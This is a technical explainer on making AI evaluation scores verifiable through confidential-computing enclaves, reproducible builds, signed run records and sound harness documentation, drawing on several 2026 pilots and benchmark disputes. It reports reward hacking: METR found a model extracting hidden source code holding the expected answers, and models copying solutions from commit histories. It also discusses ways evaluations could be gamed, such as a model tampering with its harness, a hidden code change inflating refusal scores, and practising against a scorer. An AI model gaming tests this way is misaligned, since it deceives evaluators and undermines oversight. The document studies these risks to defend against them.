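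An auditor who wants to publish only some of the prompts can give each one its own salt and combine the 500 hashes in a Merkle tree. The signed record needs only the root. The auditor could later reveal 450 prompts, with their salts and inclusion proofs, and keep the 50 most dangerous ones secret. With one shared salt, revealing the first prompt would let people test guesses about all the others.

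### The prototype's cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on MMLU, news summaries (XSum) and toxic conversations (ToxicChat). The enclave ran the model at 4 bits per parameter, and the comparison GPU ran it at 16 bits.

| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
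| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The prototype's enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the prototype's figure as 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. At these rates, a small test of 500 answers, each 200 tokens long, would still cost only about $6, though it would take 15 hours. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because large models don't fit in the enclave. The researchers expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they haven't tested this.

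"Attestable Audits" also suggests running the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This only adds security for a public build, but for a confidential audit it also adds risk, because one broken TEE is enough to leak the weights and the prompts.

### Follow-up work from 2026

*Cove*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, criticises earlier systems for building a new protocol for each kind of audit. It combines reusable steps, each with its own hardware attestation, into longer audits with several parties. Its open-source implementation runs a confidential benchmark on Intel's TDX. Reusing steps makes audits easier to set up, but each step adds a measurement that someone has to trace to source code.

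*Double Blind Evals* (2026) addresses the practical problem of writing evaluation code for a model the auditor can't access. The auditor develops the private prompts and code against a mock interface, and the real weights and prompts are combined only inside the enclave. As in Attestable Audits, the evaluation code is private, so the public would still need a trusted reviewer or later disclosure to check the scorer. Tinfoil (2026), a company that has since piloted this kind of evaluation, divides the work the same way. The auditor provides the data and code, and the AI lab provides the weights and the software that runs them.

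## Evaluation pilots by Tinfoil and OpenMined

Schnabl and colleagues tested Attestable Audits on a public model, without an outside auditor. Two pilots from 2026 involved organisations that might use such a system. The company Tinfoil and a Brussels think tank examined a large model's internal workings inside a TEE, and the non-profit OpenMined helped two outside evaluators test a proprietary Google model without showing Google their prompts. An outsider cannot use the published accounts of either pilot to trace the software it ran to reviewed source code. Tinfoil describes a good chain from source code to running software for its platform in general, but not for the image used in the pilot, and some of the software used to test the Google model was closed.

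### What the pilots tested

OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets two organisations agree on a computation over data that neither shows the other. OpenMined first tried this with a confidential GPU in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small test that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret material. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP machine at Microsoft Azure.

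Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computation. Both sides signed all the code. But the code could import any Python package, and nobody can read the source of large packages in under half an hour, so the reviewers probably read a short script and little of the software it depended on.

The later pilots used real secrets and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute followed with its own prompts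 about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, has authors from all five organisations, so these accounts all come from participants.

Tinfoil's pilot with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of the think tank Pour Demain dates from June 2026. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), which describes the pilot on Tinfoil's site, is a vendor's account of its own product. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to look inside a model to find hidden risks. The pilot ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a library from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's internal activations as it runs. Because the weights were already public, the pilot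 tested whether the method works, but not whether an AI lab would trust it.

The published accounts answer the main questions about the software only in part:

| | Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | Tinfoil and Pour Demain, 2026 | Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code | A researcher from either side wrote it, and both sides signed it | UK AISI wrote vllm-lens; other authors and reviewers not stated | The evaluator supplies it and both sides approve it; no individuals named |
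| Builder of the image | Not stated | Not stated | Google for the operating system; not stated for the PySyft container |
| Expected measurement | Not stated | Not stated for this image | Google publishes values for the operating system; no digest given for the container |
| Rebuild by an outsider | Not stated | Not stated | Impossible for the operating system and the closed Gemini code |
| Arrived after launch | Model, data and approved code | Not stated | Weights, prompts, keys, settings and approved code |

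### Tinfoil's chain from source to measurement

Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025), also a vendor's account, explains how users can check the company's platform:

1. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its enclave software on GitHub.
2. GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted build service, compiles the code and computes the measurement that the hardware should report.
3. The build job signs a record of the measurement, the repository, the commit and the build tools, and enters it in Sigstore's public log.
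4. When a user connects, Tinfoil's client program fetches the log entry and the enclave's hardware attestation.
5. The client compares the two measurements and refuses to use the enclave if they differ.

The build job itself computes the reference value r = M(d, f), so one signed record covers both the build link and the measurement link. Users therefore need neither the image nor the firmware, but a false record would mislead them about both links.

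Users have to trust GitHub to run the build faithfully, because an intruder who controlled the build service could build an altered program and log its measurement under the commit for the unaltered code. Tinfoil lists GitHub, Sigstore, the Go compiler, the hardware makers and the client program as things users still have to trust, though customers can compile the client themselves. When Tinfoil updated the article in September 2025, it was still working on reproducible builds, which would let outsiders check GitHub's builds.

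A malicious commit, which GitHub would build and record accurately, is probably a greater risk than a dishonest build service. As Tinfoil describes it, the client checks that the log entry belongs to the official repository, but the article does not mention comparing the entry's commit with a reviewed one. npm's similar check let through the malicious Red Hat packages, so an auditor should make that comparison too.

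Tinfoil writes that its enclave code fits into a handful of files, which makes a review realistic. But the pilot also needed vLLM (the program that runs the model), vllm-lens and NVIDIA's drivers, which together are far larger. Tinfoil's explanation also assumes that all the code in the enclave is public. McCann-Sayles and Verma want to serve auditors and labs that keep some of their code private, and private code would again require a trusted reviewer.

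Tinfoil appears to have addressed the risk that a virtual machine downloads an unmeasured container after launch. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method. The measured boot parameters commit to a configuration file. A small program starts first, enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPUs' own hardware attestations and adds the results to the signed report. For an evaluation, the file would have to identify the harness by digest.

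Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says that its own inference service adds a router enclave, which receives each request and verifies the model's enclave before forwarding it. Users therefore depend on the router's code to do this verification correctly. The router also gets configuration from Tinfoil's servers, so a reviewer should find out what that configuration can change.

Reading a model's activations makes it harder to show that the audited model is the one customers use. vLLM normally records a sequence of GPU instructions and replays it for each token, but vllm-lens has to switch this off to copy the activations. With replay off, the slowdown caused by the GPU's confidential mode rose from 6.7 to 33.4 percent for GLM-5.1. The audited image therefore contains different software from the image that serves customers, and has a different measurement. A lab would need other evidence,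 such as a hash of the weights, that both images run the same model.

The copying code also needs careful review because it handles the lab's most sensitive data. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators such signals without revealing the weights. Reviewers could then read the copying code once instead of for every audit.

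### Google's role in the Gemini pilots

*Double Blind Evals* presents reproducible builds as one of three mechanisms that protect the evaluation. It states that every layer of software above the chip's firmware comes from public source, and that any third party can rebuild it and get the same measurement. This claim describes the design more accurately than the pilots, and the discussion near the end of the report lists three exceptions to it.

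The plan was to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, so that reviewers could check everything except the model. Removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

NVIDIA's closed libraries present a similar problem, but customers everywhere use them, and NVIDIA gains little from a particular refusal score, whereas Google wrote the Gemini code and gains directly from a good result.

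**The operating system.** The pilots ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for computations on data from several parties. Google publishes its source code and reference values, and an outside party has validated the build process. But the build's inputs e include private signing keys, so only Google can compute d = H(B(c, e)).

Google could probably fix this by letting outsiders rebuild everything except the signatures and then copy in the published ones, since a signature can be public even if its signing key is secret. An attestable build would also solve the problem.

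Google's own service verified the hardware's attestation and signed the result. The report argues generally that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to deceive the evaluators. But if the evaluators relied on Google's signed result alone, Google could have deceived them without Intel's help. They could reduce this risk by checking Intel's signature themselves or by using a verifier that Google does not run, such as Intel's Trust Authority.

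Google therefore owned the model, supplied its closed software, ran the cloud, built the operating system and checked the hardware's report. This arrangement does little to convince the public that a score is genuine. It is better suited to the pilots' main purpose of keeping the prompts out of Google's training data, because a leak would have required a serious bug or deliberate deception, whereas an ordinary API could leak them by accident through a forgotten log file.

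The 2024 trial also depended on outside verification services, from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Neither company owned the model under test, so the conflict of interest was smaller than in the Gemini pilots. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, though users would still have to trust whoever ran it.

### What redaction can and cannot hide safely

OpenMined has a method that lets each side keep part of its code secret by uploading it with the sensitive parts blacked out. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side reads the visible code and the tool's result before approving the run. OpenMined reasons that even a secret model architecture is built from ordinary operations that are not secret, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers.

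This is a sensible defence against leaks, but it does not protect the score. A language model chooses each word by computing a number for every candidate, and a single hidden addition could raise the numbers for "I can't help with that". The addition would use only approved functions, and the model would look unusually safe to the evaluator. For the refusal rate to be meaningful, someone must read the hidden parts too.

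The approved functions must also be traceable to their source code. PySyft and the machine-learning libraries are open source, but the evaluator has to know that the container holds the published versions. *Double Blind Evals* gives PySyft's version only as "0.10.x", which does not identify a commit. A release with an image digest and a signed provenance statement would let outsiders check this part of the software, even if the Gemini code stayed closed.

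### Code and data that arrived after launch

At start-up, the enclave in the Gemini pilots received the model's weights, verification keys and security settings. The evaluators' prompts and the approved code also arrived after launch, so the launch measurement covers none of these. The measurement can identify the PySyft software, so a reviewer could confirm that PySyft waits for both sides' approval before it runs anything. To learn what the two sides approved, an outsider would need a signed record with hashes of the code, the prompts and the weights, as in Attestable Audits. It is unclear from the technical report whether the pilots produced one.

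Such hashes would have identified the version of the MLCommons benchmark, which the report gives as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The two numbers may refer to the prompts and to the criteria for judging answers, but a reader cannot tell.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them outside the enclave, so the hardware did not measure the scoring procedure. A hardware attestation from the pilot could therefore support only a claim about how the answers were produced, and readers would have to trust AVERI for any score. This is a reasonable choice when the evaluator is independent and people need to read the answers. The report gives no scores.

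Gloria Z warns that a poorly designed hash of the weights could give two different models the same value. For example, if the hash covered the numbers but not how they are arranged, someone could rearrange the model without changing the hash. It is also a mistake to hash the weights before compressing the model, because the record then identifies the original rather than the compressed version that answered the questions.

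The report also overstates the protection against changes during a run. It suggests that if an advanced model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. However, a launch measurement does not change once the software is running. The report correctly illustrates this limit earlier, with an administrator who logs in and changes the code after an outside party has seen the signed hash. Stopping a model that tampers with its harness would require separate protection, such as a read-only disk that checks each block and a sandbox that the model cannot escape.

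### A known open model as the auditor

Some audits involve questions that ordinary code cannot answer well, such as what share of a user's conversations concern work. One proposal, known as an auditor in a box, would give these questions to an open-weight language model inside a TEE. The two parties first sign a plan in which each step either runs a short Python program that both have read or sends instructions to a specified open model. The TEE then receives the private data, carries out the plan and releases only the agreed output.

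An open-source prototype runs on Tinfoil's platform. Its repository publishes the container's digest, and a Sigstore record links that configuration to the expected measurement. On each connection, the client compares this measurement with the hardware's report. But the measured software is a general program for carrying out plans, and the plan arrives after launch, so the signed record must also identify the plan. The prototype is not ready for real secrets because visitors to its demonstration can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

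The example harness could use an open model to decide which answers count as refusals. This would be better than a secret scorer because anyone could download the same weights, check their hash and repeat the judgement once the answers were public.

But the developer could also practise on a private copy of the scorer until they found a phrase that fooled it. The proposal would counter this by listing several models in the plan and picking one at random for each run, so that the phrase has to fool all of them. This makes scores harder to compare, because two scorers may disagree about borderline answers. It might be better for an evaluation to use every model on the list and publish all the results.

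The proposal would also let each side add a secret filter against such tricks. The filter could only read the data and return a few bits, which would prevent a large leak. But it could still change the score by rejecting certain answers, and the public could not check the filter against reviewed code.

### Objections from AI governance

Gloria Z considers whether governments could use TEEs to verify a treaty that restricts AI, a harder problem than verifying a single score. The post is broadly hopeful about the technology but raises doubts, several of them about the link between code and measurement. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

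Like the FOSDEM speakers, Gloria Z has doubts about software hashes that nobody can trace to source code and prefers reproducible builds. Gloria Z expects the programs that run AI models to be especially hard to reproduce because they are complex and often closed. The Gemini pilots support this expectation.

Gloria Z suggests that the most likely failure is an incomplete measurement. An environment variable or a start-up option can change a program's behaviour without changing its hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) supports this concern. The audit of this large commercial system found 28 issues, eight of high severity, and the first lesson drawn from it is never to trust data outside the measurement.

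The doubts about hardware are more fundamental, because a reproducible build doesn't protect against someone who can use or certify a chip's signing key. That person can forge an attestation by copying the measurement that honest rebuilders computed. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem, and mentions open chip designs such as OpenTitan as a slow way to reduce it.

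This problem is more serious for a treaty than for most evaluations, because a government might have influence over a chip maker and physical access to the data centre. An AI company that wants a better refusal score would have to persuade a chip maker to risk its reputation, and the evaluator can choose a data centre that the company does not control.

A TEE's attestation also covers only that TEE. An operator could start a second virtual machine on the same computer with a different model, and neither machine could detect the other. A country could hide treaty-violating work this way. Similarly, a hardware attestation for one evaluation run cannot rule out practice runs elsewhere. Keeping the prompts confidential limits the benefit of such practice, because the developer must guess what the test contains.

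## What the record must cover beyond the image: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day, 62.7 percent with one evaluation harness and 99.9 percent with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that designs the benchmark and tests models on it, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both are genuine, so a signed score has to identify the harness that produced it. An image digest only partly identifies the harness, because settings, test tasks and rules for counting results can all change a score without changing the image.

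### Two harnesses for one model

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces the conversation history with a summary when it grows too long ("compaction").

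The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made much more difference than the reasoning setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than in its best run on the Standard harness. The most expensive Provider Adapter run also cost less than the cheapest Standard run.

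OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it is right that scores from a harness that deletes a model's reasoning partly reflect the deletion. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each one.

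When a score is given without its harness, readers make false comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including The Next Web in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9 percent without naming the harness.

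A reproducible build of the Provider Adapter would let an outsider check what the harness requested, but not how OpenAI's software carried out the request. OpenAI's servers retain the reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see, and the harness only has to send the ID of the previous response. The record can at least list the API settings and the date.

### Settings and decisions outside the image

A developer could put both harnesses in one image and choose between them with a setting at launch. In the formula r = M(d, f), d and r would then be the same for both scores. Several other inputs can also stay outside the image.

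The record should include the instructions given around each task, which affect how a model behaves, and any limits on tokens or time, which can stop it before it finishes. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, lets an operator change some limits during a run, so a hash of the settings at launch may not describe the whole test.

**Number of attempts.** The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions tests that report "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Suppose the model in the example harness has a 94 percent chance of refusing each prompt on each attempt. It would refuse a given prompt five times in a row with probability

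0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73

An evaluator could report 94 or 73 percent for the same model, depending on whether one harmful answer in five counts as a failure.

Tests of coding agents usually run each task in a separate container with its own image. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Removing the histories would change the task images and probably the scores, but not the harness image. Hardware may also affect scores, so the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the machines and resources it used.

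An example on UK AISI's Inspect site uses a language model as the grader. If the harness calls that model over a network, the provider could change it between two evaluations. The record should give the grader's exact version, and the evaluator should save the grader's judgements.

**Rules for excluding runs.** In June 2026, the non-profit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

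| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. A record that listed every attempt, with its outcome and whether METR judged it to be cheating, would let readers calculate all three figures. Readers would still rely on METR's ability to detect cheating.

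Whole evaluations can also go unpublished, and signing published records would not reveal a result that a developer had kept secret. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, though it reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

### A record for the example harness

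Inspect already writes a log of every run. The table compares the fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* with what an outsider would need to interpret a score from the example harness:

| Field | Entry for the example harness | Closest information in Inspect's log |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Image digest and commit | Commit, a flag for uncommitted changes, and package versions |
| Settings | Full settings file and its hash | Settings at launch and changes during the run |
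| Model | Root hash of the weights, or the exact version and address of a remote model | Model name, address and arguments, and any fallback to another model |
| Prompts | Salted hash of the 500 prompts | Name, location, number of prompts and their IDs |
| Attempts | One per prompt, with the temperature and random seed | Number of repeats, the rule for combining them, and generation settings |
| Limits | Maximum tokens per answer and time per prompt | Limits on tokens, messages, turns, time and cost |
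| Task images | None | Sandbox type and optional configuration file |
| Scorer | Rules in the image, including the treatment of empty answers | Scorer name and arguments, and any models with other roles |
| Exclusions | Each excluded prompt ID, with the reason | Errors, unscored prompts and invalidated results |
| Answers | Hash of all 500 answers | Full text of each answer |
| Result | 470 refusals out of 500 | Scores and their edit history |
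| Run | Time, run ID and number of launches | Time and run ID |

Inspect's log covers almost every row, which makes it a good starting point. It identifies important inputs by name instead of by hash, which is its main weakness for an outside verifier. Someone could replace the prompts at the recorded location without changing the dataset entry. The flag for uncommitted changes shows that the code differed from the commit, but not how. An evaluator could add the missing hashes to the log's free-form metadata.

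The model field needs care because evaluators often test more than one version. METR, for example, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

The complete log contains the prompts, so an auditor with a confidential test cannot publish it. They could instead publish a hash of the full log, along with the log's header, which holds the settings and overall scores. They should first remove anything in the settings that reveals the test.

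Inspect also has functions for correcting a score after the run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, they keep the original value and record who made the change and why. This is useful when a grader has a bug, but someone can edit the file with another program and leave no trace. The documentation itself says, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The example harness should therefore hash the completed log inside the TEE and put the hash in the hardware's signed field. Any later correction should go in a new signed record that refers to the first, for instance using in-toto's format for signed results.

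An auditor can repeat a run by exporting its settings:

```
inspect log export-config logs/refusal_run.eval > run.yaml
inspect eval --run-config run.yaml
```

The exported file includes the task, model, generation settings and limits, but the auditor still needs the original image to get the same packages. UK AISI warns that retrying or rescoring a log runs code named in the log, so an auditor should use an isolated machine when the log comes from a developer they don't trust.

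### Why a fixed image gives varying answers

Even with every field fixed, a second run may not give exactly 470 refusals. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a number zᵢ, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software normally draws the next token at random from these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the largest number.

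GPU arithmetic can still change the answer, because computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the chip, the software libraries and how many other requests it is processing. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first. All the text after that token may then differ too.

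UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows four runs of one test question. The model answered incorrectly in the first run because it had trouble forming a function call. Looking at each run separately helps an evaluator decide whether such an inconsistency comes from the model or from the test.

For the example harness, suppose again that each prompt has a 94 percent chance of a refusal, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the score is then

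√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. If the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses others, the score varies less. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3 points. Publishing only the best of ten would instead raise the expected score from 94 to about 95.6 percent, which is why the record needs the number of launches. Chance of this size can't explain a gap like the one between ARC Prize's two harnesses.

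On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize's table gives only one score per setting, so readers can't tell how much of that difference is due to chance.

An auditor can check the result in two parts. First, they rerun the model and check whether the new score is within the expected range. They shouldn't require an exact match. Second, without using the model, they confirm the hash of the saved answers from the original run and pass those answers through the rebuilt scorer. If the scorer uses fixed rules, it should count exactly 470 refusals again.

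### Accurate records of flawed tests

An evaluation can have a complete record and still use a flawed test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from open-source projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a fault in the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

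The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems, or about 82. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests accepted only solutions with a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. If a model that hadn't seen the answers couldn't solve any of the 82, it could score at most 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

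OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions from memory. Some auditors keep their test data hidden for this reason.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4 percent), while human engineers identified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

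The errors don't all lower the scores. The best model passed 80.3 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if 30 percent were broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was less likely to find this flaw because it started from problems that a model often failed. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming low scores on the benchmark, although it published evidence of memorisation by its own model.

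A developer could run either benchmark from a reproducible image, with full provenance and a valid hardware attestation, and still publish a misleading score. If the record listed the result for every task, readers could remove the broken tasks once someone found them and recalculate old scores without rerunning the models.

### What the EU, Illinois and California require

According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, these companies must use methods that draw out a model's full capabilities and match its expected use, including suitable tools, prompts and computing time. This would be a reason to look at the Provider Adapter score on ARC-AGI-3, since a regulator who saw only the Standard score could underestimate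 what Astra can do.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that companies must normally use qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists a requirement that evaluations be reproducible and transparent. "Reproducible" could mean here that another evaluator can repeat the test and get a similar result, which would not require a bit-for-bit reproducible image.

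Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, and must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The audit covers the company rather than each evaluation score.

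According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law also requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, to make their claims easier to verify, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. A machine-readable summary is easier to compare with other records, but the format alone doesn't show which software produced a result.

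California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment would help the public find out who conducted an audit, but it wouldn't identify the harness.

None of the requirements described above specifically calls for image digests, signed build records or hardware attestations. The legal texts are more detailed than these summaries, so a developer should check them before assuming that no such duty applies. In Illinois, a developer could keep the evaluation record, the image and its saved packages alongside the information it must retain for five years.
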